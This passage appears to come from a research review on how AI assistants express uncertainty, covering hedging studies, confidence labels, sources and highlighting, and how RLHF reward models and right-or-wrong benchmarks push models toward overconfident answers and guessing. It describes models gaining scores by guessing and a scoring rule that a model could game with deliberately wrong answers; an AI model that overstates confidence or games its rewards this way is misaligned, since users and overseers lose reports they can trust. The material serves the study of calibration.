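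The phrases themselves may explain part of the result. GPT-4o's most common hedges were close to "I think it is" in Japanese and "It could be" in English. Raters in each language had classed these as weak, but the Japanese phrases may have sounded a little surer. Even so, developers can't assume that English hedges will have the same effect when translated.

The finding may also apply within one language. If people discount hedges they hear constantly, users of an assistant that begins every reply with "I think" will learn to ignore the phrase.

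### How models and people convert phrases into numbers

To choose the right hedge, a model needs to predict how much confidence a reader will infer from it. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) collected hedged sentences written by four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. They asked people on Mechanical Turk to score the confidence of 10,000 sentences from 0 to 100, with five people per sentence.

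Tao and colleagues then identified raters who had followed the instructions carefully, and kept only scores close to the average that these raters gave for each level of confidence. This left 12,762 of the 50,000 scores, and only 1,622 sentences still had at least three scores. They used this filter to remove careless answers, but it probably also removed honest disagreement about what the hedges meant.

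GPT-5's estimates of the remaining scores had a typical (root-mean-square) error of about 14 points. With a prompt from earlier research that asked how decisive each sentence was, its error was about 17 points. A much smaller model that the researchers trained on human ratings had an error of about 7 points. The errors would be larger for individual users than for these averages, since the filter had removed most of the disagreement.

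According to Tao and colleagues, Belem and colleagues (2024) found that the probabilities models assigned to hedges depended heavily on the models' prior assumptions. A model might therefore read "unlikely" as a higher probability in a sentence it already treats as true.

Users' misreadings of confidence phrases add to models' own errors in choosing them. When GPT-5 mini answered a set of general knowledge questions in its usual way, the confidence in its wording barely separated right answers from wrong ones (an AUC of 0.54). Telling the model to hedge when uncertain raised the AUC to 0.60. On a harder set of questions, the same instruction raised it from 0.76 to 0.81, with refusals counted as zero confidence.

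### When the AI states no confidence

Most chatbot answers contain no hedge or other confidence phrase, but users still form an impression of how sure the AI is. Rathi and colleagues note that people tend to rely on a plain statement even more than on one with words such as "I'm confident".

People may also assume from the start that a machine is sure of itself. In *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*, Colombatto and Fleming (2026) tested this in seven experiments with 52 to 113 participants each. In the first, people watched another "participant" and a "robot" decide which of two grainy images contained a faint striped pattern. After each choice, they rated how confident the other had seemed, from 0 to 100. The same rules generated both sets of choices and response times, so the two differed only in label and picture.

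| Task | Confidence attributed to the AI | Confidence attributed to the person |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the pattern ("robot") | 54 | 46 |
| The same, with fast, regular response times | 64 | 52 |
| The same, with a "computer algorithm" and no picture | 57 | 48 |
| Saying which country has more people | 63 | 59 |
| Naming the emotion on a face | 70 | 70 |

In the population task, the researchers took real people's answers and randomly attributed each one to a person or an algorithm. This task is the most like asking a chatbot a question, and the gap was only four points. The emotion task showed no overall difference, though ratings depended on whether people had watched the human or the algorithm first.

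Colombatto and Fleming think people assume machines are more confident because they expect machines to be more accurate at some tasks. To test this, they had participants watch two algorithms, one right 79% of the time and the other 54%. Both then performed equally well, but participants still attributed more confidence to the one that had done better earlier (59 against 55). In the first experiment, the gap between AI and human also narrowed as people watched more choices, but it did not disappear.

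When response times varied, people also judged faster choices to be more confident. A chatbot that answers a difficult question within a second may seem sure of its answer just because it replied quickly.

The assumption affected people's decisions. In another experiment, people who received advice that disagreed with their choice changed it more often when the advice came from an algorithm. They also rated the AI as more competent and trustworthy than the human adviser in every task except the one about emotions.

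None of the participants used a chatbot that explained itself in sentences, and most of the tasks involved looking at images. But if users do expect an AI to be sure, they may be more surprised when an assistant hedges than when a person does. Colombatto and Fleming did not test stated doubt, so their results can't show whether that surprise would help or hurt the assistant.

### Information, incompetence or politeness

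A user can take a hedge as information about the question, as a sign that the assistant doesn't know enough, or as a polite way of speaking. Only the second reading gives the user a reason to think less of the assistant. The table shows how each reading would affect a user who is told "It's possible that the drug caused your rash."

| How the user takes the hedge | Belief in this answer | Trust in the assistant's next answer |
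|---|---|---|
| The cause is hard to establish | Lower | About the same |
| The assistant is out of its depth | Lower | Lower |
| The assistant is being tactful | About the same, or higher | About the same |

An experiment can therefore distinguish the first two readings by checking whether doubt about one answer spreads to others. Kim and colleagues' results roughly fit this pattern. First-person hedges seemed to make people warier of unhedged answers too, while impersonal hedges did not. In van der Bles and colleagues' experiments, verbal caveats lowered trust in a number more than trust in its source, which suggests readers took the caveats mainly as information.

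The best evidence that people interpret hedges as politeness comes from human conversation. Ulmer and colleagues explain that people hedge more when they speak to someone of higher status and when the consequences are serious. Listeners seem to allow for this. In a 2006 study by Bonnefon and Villejoubert, people took "possible" to mean a higher probability when it referred to deafness than when it referred to insomnia, although the two conditions were equally common. Listeners may have thought the speaker was softening bad news.

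If users assume a chatbot hedges out of the same tact, they will overestimate the risk that its hedges about serious illnesses are meant to convey. "It's possible that this is cancer" could then frighten someone whose risk is small.

The other experiments can't distinguish between the three readings. Steyvers and colleagues measured only how much people believed each answer. In the geography experiment, someone who chose to look up the capital of Kiribati might have doubted the AI's competence or just thought the question was hard. The Japanese results suggest that people treat some hedges as convention, but the researchers didn't ask participants what they thought the phrases meant.

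To cover all three, researchers would have to ask users about the hedged answer, the next unhedged answer and the reason for the hedge. Satisfaction ratings alone couldn't show whether users still approved of a hedged answer because the hedge informed them or because they didn't notice it.

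## Interface designs for showing uncertainty

Developers can show doubt outside the sentence, with a label, a coloured highlight or a link, so that they don't have to depend on how users interpret "likely". Each design requires the user to do something different. The table uses invented details to show how six designs would apply to Copilot's wrong answer about spironolactone.

| Design | What the user sees | What the user must do |
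|---|---|---|
| Confidence label | "Low confidence" under the answer | Decide whether to check, and find somewhere to do it |
| Percentage | "30% confidence" under the answer | Decide what the number means and whether it is high enough |
| Highlighted passage | The words "FDA-approved" shaded red | Work out what might be wrong with those words |
| Source | A link to an FDA page about the drug | Open the page and compare it with the answer |
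| Details on demand | A marker that opens a note on how common use differs from official approval | Notice the marker and read the note |
| Clarifying question | "Do you mean approved by the FDA, or prescribed by doctors?" | Reply before getting an answer |

### What people make of labels and percentages

*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) studied several of these designs through interviews, a survey and a large experiment. Some of the researchers work or used to work at Meta, which has its own chatbot.

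In the interviews, eight people aged 16 to 29 looked at mock-ups of a chatbot answering a question about a medicine's side effects. They all wanted to know how confident the chatbot was, and most preferred a percentage to a label because it seemed more exact. But they disagreed about what the percentage meant. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One assumed that a very confident chatbot had already checked its answer, so she wouldn't need to. Several switched between meanings during their interviews.

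These readings lead to different behaviour. Someone who takes "85%" as the chance that the dose is correct might still check it, while someone who thinks the chatbot has verified the dose has no reason to.

People also disagree about how confident a model must be before they trust its answer. *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (2024) quotes participants who had used a model's numerical confidence. One became very sceptical below 50%, another started to investigate below 45%, and a third was comfortable with anything above 40%. A score of 42% would reassure the third participant but make the first very sceptical. Which reaction is reasonable depends on the question, because an answer with 42% confidence is worse than a coin toss on a yes-or-no question but may be the best available when there are ten possibilities.

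Warren and colleagues showed each of 5,151 US adults a screenshot of one chatbot answer, either right or wrong, about the care of a snake plant, a physics calculation or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The wrong answer about the drug gave a starting dose five times the right one. Some people saw only the answer, while others also saw one of five indicators: a high or low confidence label, the same information in a chat bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%), source icons, or source icons with a sentence expressing high or low confidence.

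Trust was slightly higher with labels than with percentages (d = 0.13). It was also slightly higher with source icons than with percentages, but no indicator differed significantly in trust from having none. So the percentages that interviewees preferred didn't increase trust. Perhaps "85%", unlike "high confidence", reminds people of the other 15%.

These averages combine high and low confidence, so they don't show how much a low-confidence warning lowers ratings. When the researchers separated the two, people rated the accuracy of answers marked high confidence at 3.77 out of 5 and those marked low confidence at 3.62. The same participants rated correct answers at 3.77 and wrong ones at 3.62. The indicator affected their ratings about as much as whether the answer was correct, although it was no more likely to show high confidence on correct answers than on wrong ones.

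### After people learn whether the answer was right

The researchers then told participants whether the chatbot had been right and asked them to rate it again. The type of indicator no longer had a detectable effect on trust (p = 0.12), but correctness had a very large one (d = 1.9). If the ratings follow a bell curve, a participant who had seen a correct answer would trust the chatbot more than one who had seen a wrong answer about 91% of the time.

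Participants also said how likely they were to use the chatbot and to recommend it, which bears more directly on approval.

| Final rating (1–5) | Answer was right | Answer was wrong | Effect of indicator type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely to use the chatbot | 3.58 | 1.76 | None detected (p = 0.40) |
| Likely to recommend it | 3.32 | 1.60 | None detected (p = 0.36) |

With more than 5,000 participants, a moderate effect of the indicators would probably have shown up. So developers have little reason to expect a confidence display by itself to drive people away or attract them. But the paper doesn't report these two ratings separately for high and low confidence. If low-confidence indicators put people off and high-confidence ones appealed to them, the two effects could have cancelled out.

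The interviewees expected confident mistakes to be especially damaging. One said he would be "very mad" and would probably stop using AI. In the experiment, trust fell by an average of 0.57 points among people who had seen high confidence and 0.41 among those who had seen low confidence. Warren and colleagues suggest that people may judge a confident error harshly because it breaks the expectation the indicator created. However, high confidence had also raised people's first ratings, so the larger fall may come at least partly from a higher starting point and doesn't show that the confident chatbot ended up less trusted.

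The experiment is also a weak test of whether calibrated advisers eventually win users' approval. Participants couldn't judge a chatbot's calibration from one answer. They had no decision to make either, so the warning couldn't help them avoid a mistake.

### Highlighted passages

A label covers the whole answer, but often only one detail is wrong. Highlighting shows the user where to look.

Highlighting information by the model's confidence helped people make better decisions in a product research experiment reported in *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023). On a hard task where the model's first answer was unreliable, 26% of people without highlighting made the right decision, compared with 53% when the system highlighted low-confidence information and 58% when it highlighted both low- and high-confidence information.

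People rated the search experience slightly lower with highlighting. The rating was 4.2 without highlights, 3.9 with low-confidence highlights and 3.7 with both kinds. The drop from 4.2 to 3.9 could be due to chance. For the user, doubling the share of correct decisions seems worth this small loss in satisfaction, but a developer who tracked only ratings would have dropped the feature.

The result depends on what the system highlights. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* tested word-by-word highlighting with 192 people and eight medical questions, half of which the AI answered wrongly. The system shaded words darker red when the model gave them a lower probability, and users could hover over a word to see its score. Other participants saw a score for each reasoning step, a single score for the whole answer, or no score.

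Highlighted words made people agree with the AI more often. Scores for steps or whole answers didn't increase agreement, but they made people less confident in their own answers. People who saw scores for steps also searched the web less and opened fewer links. No design reliably improved accuracy. The scores were produced differently across designs, so the results reflect how the scores were produced as well as how they were shown.

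These probabilities partly reflect the choice of wording, so a model might split the probability between "approved" and "authorised" while giving high probabilities to the other words in a false claim. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) points out that users have to understand the difference between uncertainty about wording and uncertainty about facts to make sense of the highlights. Users who don't may treat the unshaded words as verified, which could explain the extra agreement.

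Warren and colleagues describe other tests with mixed results. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, highlighting uncertain passages reduced reliance on wrong answers but also made people reject more right ones. Do and colleagues highlighted text according to how factual it was, which made answers easier to check and increased trust. In another study, programmers worked faster when the code they would probably need to edit was highlighted, and they preferred having the highlights. Knowing which code will probably need editing is more useful than knowing which words the model gave a low probability.

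### Sources and visible contradictions

Sources let users judge an answer without knowing the model's confidence. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of sources on 308 people. Its lead researcher also led the experiment with hedged Copilot answers. Each participant answered eight hard factual questions with help from an AI that was wrong on half of them. They could open the AI's links but were asked not to do their own searches.

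After each answer, participants could write a follow-up question or choose the option "I'm satisfied with the current response and would not ask a follow-up question." The last two columns show how many chose that option. This is an imperfect measure of satisfaction, because a good answer can also make people curious.

| What came with the AI's answer | Correct, AI right | Correct, AI wrong | Satisfied, AI right | Satisfied, AI wrong |
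|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 22% | 29% | 35% |
| An explanation | 78% | 17% | 72% | 72% |
| Three sources | 73% | 32% | 66% | 53% |
| Both | 80% | 23% | 87% | 74% |

Explanations made people more satisfied and more likely to follow the AI, whether it was right or wrong. Sources improved both decisions and satisfaction, which few other designs have done. People were most satisfied when they got both explanations and sources, but they then resisted wrong answers hardly better than when they got neither. A developer who chose the most satisfying design would therefore lose most of the protection against wrong answers that sources alone provide.

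Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a source. When the AI was wrong, people who opened at least one source got 37% of the questions right, compared with 24% for those who had sources but didn't open them. Opening a source roughly doubled the time spent on a question. People who opened one also rated the AI's justification for its answer lower (4.58 against 5.08 out of 7), so the approval gained by showing sources came largely from people who didn't read them. The sources may have exposed weaknesses in the answers, or people may have opened them because they already doubted the answers.

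Users can also catch an error when the answer contradicts itself. One wrong answer claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. Participants got 30% of questions right when the AI's false explanation contained such a contradiction, compared with 17% when it was consistent. They also rated the contradictory explanations lower (5.13 against 5.59). Only three of the twelve false explanations contradicted themselves, so differences between the questions may account for some of this. Still, the result suggests that if a developer polishes an answer by removing the contradiction but leaves the false claim, users will like the answer more and be misled more often.

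Placing evidence next to each claim saves the user from opening a link. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested this for answers about academic papers with 26 people, who each used both this interface and a simpler one. They trusted the language model less with the detailed evidence (d = 0.44), but their reliance and confidence did not change significantly. Lower trust without a clear change in reliance is a bad outcome for a developer, though the study was small. One explanation in the paper is that the evidence showed some users the model's errors, while others valued being able to verify its claims.

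The sources in Kim and colleagues' study were real and relevant, but a chatbot may cite a page that doesn't support its answer. In *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, Sohn, Hong and Park tested whether a hedge helps users notice this mismatch. People opened the source 70% of the time when the answer began with "I'm not sure" and 30% when it didn't. The hedge reduced acceptance from 60% to 50% when the citation was irrelevant, and from 63% to 57% when it was relevant.

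This pilot had six participants and didn't measure satisfaction. The reported figures also imply that people who hadn't opened the source accepted about 99% of answers with irrelevant citations but only 62% of those with relevant ones, which is odd because they had little way to tell the two apart. It is plausible that a hedge leads people to open the source, but this needs a larger test.

### Details on demand in long answers

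A long answer may contain dozens of claims, too many for most people to check. In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) first asked 12 daily users of language models to read long answers and mark anything that seemed doubtful. These readers wanted to see the most doubtful parts first, with more detail only if they asked for it.

The researchers then built U-Lens, which highlights doubtful passages and ranks them by priority. Clicking on a passage opens a card that explains what might be wrong and suggests how to check it. Eighteen people tested both U-Lens and a simpler display that labelled each sentence as having low, medium or high support. With each display, they could make five checks on an answer before passing it to an imaginary teammate. Both displays used the same trained estimate of factual support, so the test mainly compared presentation, although U-Lens also looked for tension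 between statements.

| Measure | Sentence labels | U-Lens |
|---|---|---|
| Time to complete the task | 28.8 minutes | 22.3 minutes |
| Checks wasted on text without an error (out of five) | 1.75 | 0.13 |
| Correct judgments about the checked text | 62.5% | 72.5% (not significant) |
| Mental demand (1–7) | 5.6 | 3.9 |
| Frustration (1–7) | 3.8 | 2.6 |

U-Lens clearly helped people choose what to check, but there is less evidence that it helped them judge what they found. People liked it better than the labels, rating its overall support for handling uncertainty at 5.7 out of 7, compared with 3.1. One participant asked "what exactly are you questioning?" to explain the problem with being told only that a sentence is low-confidence.

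Eight participants found the cards too long or repetitive, and six worried that jumping between marked passages broke up their reading. One spent extra time looking for errors that U-Lens might have missed, but another said there was "no way" he would check a sentence it hadn't marked. Highlighting most of the errors in an answer may therefore make the remaining ones harder to catch.

### Asking a question before answering

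Some uncertainty is about what the user wants, and the assistant can reduce it by asking. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, studied the effects of asking with 180 people, who each evaluated an AI's plans for three everyday decisions. In one, the user needed a smart lock installed within a week. Half the participants first answered two questions about their preferences, such as whether they would rather install the lock themselves, and the plan followed their replies. Everyone received one sound plan and two that each broke a requirement, for instance by recommending a lock that took two weeks to arrive.

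The questions increased satisfaction from 4.9 to 5.3 out of 7. People also felt that the assistant understood their needs better, though their trust in it didn't change significantly.

People who had answered questions made less careful decisions. They spent an average of 55 seconds reviewing each plan, compared with 81 seconds for people who hadn't, and accepted 52% of the flawed plans unchanged, compared with 39%. They also accepted more of the sound plans (76% against 61%). Some of this extra acceptance is reasonable, because the other group's plans followed randomly chosen preferences and probably suited that group less well.

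A late delivery is still unacceptable, even in a plan that fits better. Among people who had answered questions, 60% accepted a plan with an error in a part they had been asked about, and 43% accepted one with an error elsewhere. Someone who asked to install the lock and sees that the plan follows this request may feel that the matter is settled and overlook that the delivery is late.

Clarifying questions thus have roughly the opposite effect to first-person hedges, which lowered trust intention but made people more careful. Clarifying questions also can't replace hedges when the doubt is about a fact. Asking whether the user means "approved" or "prescribed" would help if Copilot had misunderstood the question about spironolactone, but not if it had got the approval wrong.

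### Which design suits which situation

Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 US adults who used AI at least once a month. They asked how important it was to know when a chatbot isn't confident.

| Topic | Share who considered it important |
|---|---|
| Health or medical advice | 79% |
| Legal matters | 77% |
| Financial decisions | 72% |
| Everyday information, such as recipes | 59% |
| Relationship and family advice | 58% |
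| Role-playing, entertainment or games | 42% |

People most want warnings where mistakes have serious consequences, but asking the AI for its confidence was one of the least common ways they checked answers. Developers therefore have to decide when to show doubt rather than rely on users to ask. In the experiment, people were also more sceptical of the medical answers whichever uncertainty indicator they saw, so a warning on a medical answer may lower approval less because users already expect some risk.

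The choice of design should also depend on how well the system's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. None of these experiments varied both this and the stakes, so the suggestions in the next table are a judgment based on separate results.

| | Confidence separates right from wrong well | Confidence separates them poorly |
|---|---|---|
| High stakes, such as a drug dose | Highlight the doubtful claim, with the reason and the relevant passage from a source | Show a source passage for every important claim, and no confidence score |
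| Low stakes, such as plant care | Label the few doubtful answers, with details behind a click | Offer links, and no confidence score |

The case for showing sources is strongest when confidence estimates are poor, because an FDA page is just as useful whatever the model's estimate. The source has to support the answer, and for a drug dose the assistant should show the relevant sentence, since most people won't open a link. Highlighting uncertain text requires much better estimates, because false alarms waste users' time and leaving an error unhighlighted gives them a reason not to check it.

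The choice between a label and a percentage depends on how finely the system can grade its answers. If it can only separate answers that are usually right from those that are often wrong, "73%" would be falsely precise, and two labels would convey all the information available. A percentage is worth the confusion it causes when the system is well calibrated and the user has to weigh the cost of a precaution against the risk, as when deciding whether to salt a road. The assistant could reduce the confusion by writing "about 7 in 10 answers like this are right", which makes clear that it hasn't already checked this one.

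Clarifying questions suit any request with more than one plausible meaning, whatever the stakes. They are the easiest of these designs to justify on user satisfaction alone. For an expensive decision, the assistant should also list the user's requirements beside the finished plan, with the delivery date next to the deadline, because people who have just answered questions are less likely to check the plan against their requirements themselves.

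## How rater preferences and test scores treat hedging in training

Training affects how much doubt an assistant expresses. After a model has learned to predict text, developers refine it, often using records of which answers people preferred. They also compare models on tests with known answers. Both practices can teach an assistant to sound surer than it should, but for different reasons.

### From a rater's choice to an assistant's habit

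Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has three steps. Raters compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices by scoring each answer. The assistant then answers many questions, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

Suppose raters compare "Yes, spironolactone is FDA-approved for acne" with the same claim prefaced by "I'm not sure, but it seems like". Both answers are wrong, but few raters would know that. Say 55% pick the unhedged answer and 45% pick the hedged one.

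Developers usually train reward models on the assumption that a rater prefers the flat answer with probability 1/(1 + e^−d), where d is the flat answer's score minus the hedged answer's score. If raters prefer the flat answer 55% of the time, the best-fitting value of d is ln(55/45), or about 0.20.

The last step trains the assistant to score higher, but developers normally penalise it for moving too far from the original model. If β is the strength of this penalty, ideal training multiplies the original odds of the flat answer by e^(d/β). The table shows the result for an assistant that originally gave the two answers equally often.

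| Strength of penalty (β) | Flat answer | Hedged answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 45% |
| 0.1 | 88% | 12% |
| 0.05 | 98% | 2% |

With a strong penalty, the assistant gives each answer as often as raters preferred it. If the penalty is weak, it nearly always gives the answer that a slim majority preferred, so people who prefer the hedged answer rarely see it.

Real training may stop short of this ideal, and reward models also respond to other features of an answer. But "I'm not sure" can begin an answer to almost any question, so even a slight preference against it can have a broad effect. Raters who looked up the drug would probably favor the hedge, since a hedged error is better than a confident one. Whether training discourages hedging therefore depends partly on how much time and knowledge raters have.

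### Early evidence from raters and reward models

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, looked for this bias in models available in 2023. Before RLHF, GPT-3 and Llama 2 models hedged more often than they expressed certainty, but afterwards they did the reverse. The researchers also had an open reward model score the opening words of replies to questions about capital cities. Plain openings averaged 4.03, certain ones such as "I'm 100% certain" averaged 0.82, and hedged ones averaged −1.86.

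The pattern was much weaker in the data used to train this reward model. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the answers that raters rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected answers (2.95% against 2.72%). Zhou and colleagues conclude that raters dislike uncertainty but have no particular preference for certainty.

These counts don't control for answer quality. When the researchers asked nine models exam questions, hedged answers were right 32% of the time and answers expressing certainty 53%. If hedged answers in the preference data were also worse on average, raters may have rejected some of them for their errors.

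Losing hedges matters because users treat plain statements as confident ones. In a trivia game, people relied on an AI's answers about 90% of the time when it stated them plainly or expressed certainty. When it hedged, they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time.

Other participants played 50 rounds and learned after each one whether they had decided well. When Marvin hedged only wrong answers, they made the right choice 97% of the time. In another version, Marvin gave five confident wrong answers during the first 20 rounds. Participants made the right choice 76% of the time in those five rounds, and only 86% of the time in the rounds where Marvin's confidence was accurate. When Marvin instead hedged five right answers, the figures were 66% and 98%. Too much caution led to more wrong choices at first, but people recovered from it. Each version had only about 25 participants, and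 the game measured their decisions, not how much they liked Marvin.

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) ruled out differences in quality by having reward models score two copies of the same answer. They attached a high confidence score (7 to 10) to one copy and a low one (0 to 3) to the other. The copy with the higher number consistently scored higher, whether the answer was good or bad. Training data for reward models rarely include such numbers, so the models had probably learned this preference from other confident wording.

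This experiment shows what assistants are rewarded for in training, which may differ from what people want. A reward model can turn a weak or accidental pattern in raters' choices into a rule that few raters would endorse.

### Newer reward models

The bias has persisted beyond the models of 2023. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including the one Zhou and colleagues had used. They compared "The answer is…" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is…" on questions with known answers. Ideally, a reward model would rank an unhedged right answer highest, followed by a hedged right answer, a hedged wrong answer and an unhedged wrong answer.

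The table shows how much less often each model preferred the right answer to an unhedged wrong one when the right answer was hedged. The last column gives the same figure after a correction.

| Reward model | Accuracy lost to the hedge (points) | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, used by Zhou and colleagues | 9.4 | −3.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 30.6 | −1.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.1 | 1.8 |
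| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 22.6 | 0.5 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 27.1 | 0.8 |

Accuracy fell by 22.6 points on average. Skywork-Llama-8B led a public ranking of reward models at the time, yet on school mathematics it scored a hedged right answer above an unhedged wrong one only 26.5% of the time. The older model's accuracy fell least, probably because it started lower. In a related test, it was no better than chance at picking right answers.

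When both answers were wrong, the models generally preferred the one without hedging. AllenAI-Llama-8B was an exception on one set of questions, where it chose the hedged one 62.6% of the time. The size of the bias therefore varies with the subject as well as the model.

To correct the models, Fein and colleagues found and removed the direction in each model's internal activity that separates hedged from direct wording. Average accuracy on a general test of reward models stayed at 70.1%. The corrected models still tended to score direct wording higher on questions they could judge correctly, but mostly scored hedged wording higher on those they got wrong. The models apparently had some information about their own uncertainty, which their bias against hedged wording had obscured.

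*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that removing one bias may strengthen another. For example, a developer who penalised long answers might also discourage hedges, since explaining doubts takes more words.

Fein and colleagues tested small, openly available reward models and didn't train assistants with them. The private models that large developers use may behave differently, but assistants' answers also suggest that the problem persists. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models hedged in only 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones, and their wording separated the two only slightly better than chance (an AUC of 0.56). These figures don't show which part of training is responsible.

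### Why right-or-wrong tests reward guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), the OpenAI paper that Xing was responding to, puts much of the blame for hallucinations on tests. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with any chance of being right, however small, therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining.

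Suppose two models can each reliably answer 70 of 100 test questions. On the other 30, one answers "I don't know" and the other guesses, getting 10 right. The guesser ranks higher, with a score of 80 to 70, although it has no more information and gave 20 wrong answers.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade answers on a ten-point scale and can give partial credit. Judging by its rubric, though, "I don't know" may still score below a "fair" answer containing a hallucination. Kalai and colleagues argue that separate tests for hallucination don't solve the problem, because a model that abstains will still look worse on all the others.

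They propose changing the scoring of established tests instead. Each question would state a confidence threshold, t. A right answer would earn one point, "I don't know" would earn nothing, and a wrong answer would lose t/(1 − t) points. If a model has probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t).

Answering beats abstaining when this expected score is above zero. Multiplying by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) > t(1 − p), and adding pt to each side leaves p > t. With this penalty, answering is worthwhile only when confidence exceeds the stated threshold.

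With a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper's text gives 2, which doesn't match its own formula.)

| Chance of being right | Expected score, right-or-wrong test | Expected score, penalty of 3 | Better choice with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.6 | 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 | "I don't know" |
| 80% | 0.8 | 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 | Answer |

In the example with two models, the honest one would keep its 70 points, while the guesser would fall from 80 to 20.

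Some human exams, including earlier versions of the American SAT, have used similar penalties. Kalai and colleagues want each question to state the threshold because there is no single correct penalty. If the threshold isn't stated, a cautious model does best under some penalties and a bold one under others. Stating it lets the same model guess when the penalty for errors is low and abstain when it is high.

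The proposal covers whether a model should answer, but not how it should word the answer. With a threshold of 75%, a model should answer at either 76% or 99% confidence, and telling the user how sure it is doesn't raise its score.

### Rewarding calibrated confidence

Developers can use the same scoring rule to train and test a model. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) proposes a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. Under this rule, a model can expect a higher reward from answering than from saying "I don't know" when its confidence is above λ/(1 + λ). The paper suggests a λ of 1 for homework help, which sets the threshold at 50%, and a λ of 100 for medical diagnosis, which sets it at about 99%.

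Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to state its confidence as a percentage with each answer. The reward was 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier penalty, the squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome. The table gives the expected reward for three stated confidence levels.

| Actual chance of being right | Says 60% | Says 80% | Says 100% |
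|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| 80% | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.60 |

In both rows, the honest statement earns the most. A model that deliberately gives a wrong answer with 0% confidence avoids the Brier penalty but earns nothing. An honest statement about an answer with probability p of being right earns p² on average. The model therefore does best by giving its most likely answer and reporting its true confidence.

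Some measures of calibration lack this property. A logarithmic penalty also favours honest confidence, but for an answer with a 50% chance of being right, the expected reward is 0.5 − ln 2, or about −0.19. The model would get a higher reward, 0, by deliberately giving a wrong answer with 0% confidence.

Damani and colleagues trained a fairly small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the relevant paragraphs so the model sometimes lacked the evidence it needed. They tested it on similar questions and on six other sets.

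| Training | Accuracy, similar questions | Calibration error | AUC | Accuracy, other questions | Calibration error | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| With the Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

With the right-or-wrong reward, the calibration error of 0.37 on similar questions equals the share of wrong answers. A model that always reported 100% confidence would produce exactly these figures, including the AUC of 0.50. Adding the Brier penalty almost eliminated the calibration error, and confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones much better, with little loss of accuracy. Calibration was worse on unfamiliar kinds of question but still better than with the other methods.

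Leng and colleagues instead corrected the preference for high confidence during RLHF. One method retrains the reward model to favour high confidence on answers that raters chose and low confidence on those they rejected. Another leaves the reward model unchanged and adjusts the reward during training, so that high confidence raises the reward only when an answer scores better than recent answers.

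On a test of common sense, the second method reduced a Llama 3 model's calibration error from 0.17 to 0.05, while accuracy stayed at about 77%. But the AUC remained at 0.58, because the model had mostly learned to claim less confidence overall, not to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Damani and colleagues' method improved both calibration error and AUC, perhaps because it used known right answers, whereas Leng and colleagues' relied on preferences. However, preferences are also available for requests with no single right answer, such as how to word an apology.

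Training a model to be better calibrated doesn't have to make it worse at conversation. On MT-Bench, a test of general conversation, Leng and colleagues' two methods scored 8.05 and 7.87, compared with 8.00 for ordinary RLHF. These scores don't show how users would rate the confidence statements themselves, and Damani and colleagues measured accuracy and calibration, not approval.

### Test designers' scoring and users' taste

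Explanations of overconfident assistants often combine rater preferences and test scores. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), for instance, describes benchmarks, leaderboards and reward models together as discouraging abstention. But raters and tests treat a hedged answer differently. The next table assumes that tests grade only the answer itself, and that raters dislike doubt and can't spot errors in the answer.

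| Reply | Right-or-wrong test | Test with a penalty of 3 | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, right | 1 | 1 | Favourable |
| Hedged, right | 1 | 1 | Less favourable |
| Flat, wrong | 0 | −3 | Favourable |
| Hedged, wrong | 0 | −3 | Less favourable |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 0 | Probably least favourable |

A right-or-wrong test therefore discourages abstention, but hedging doesn't affect the score. An assistant could say "I'm not sure, but" before every guess without losing a point. Raters' preferences and test scores can both explain why assistants rarely abstain, but if assistants also rarely hedge, raters' preferences are the more direct explanation.

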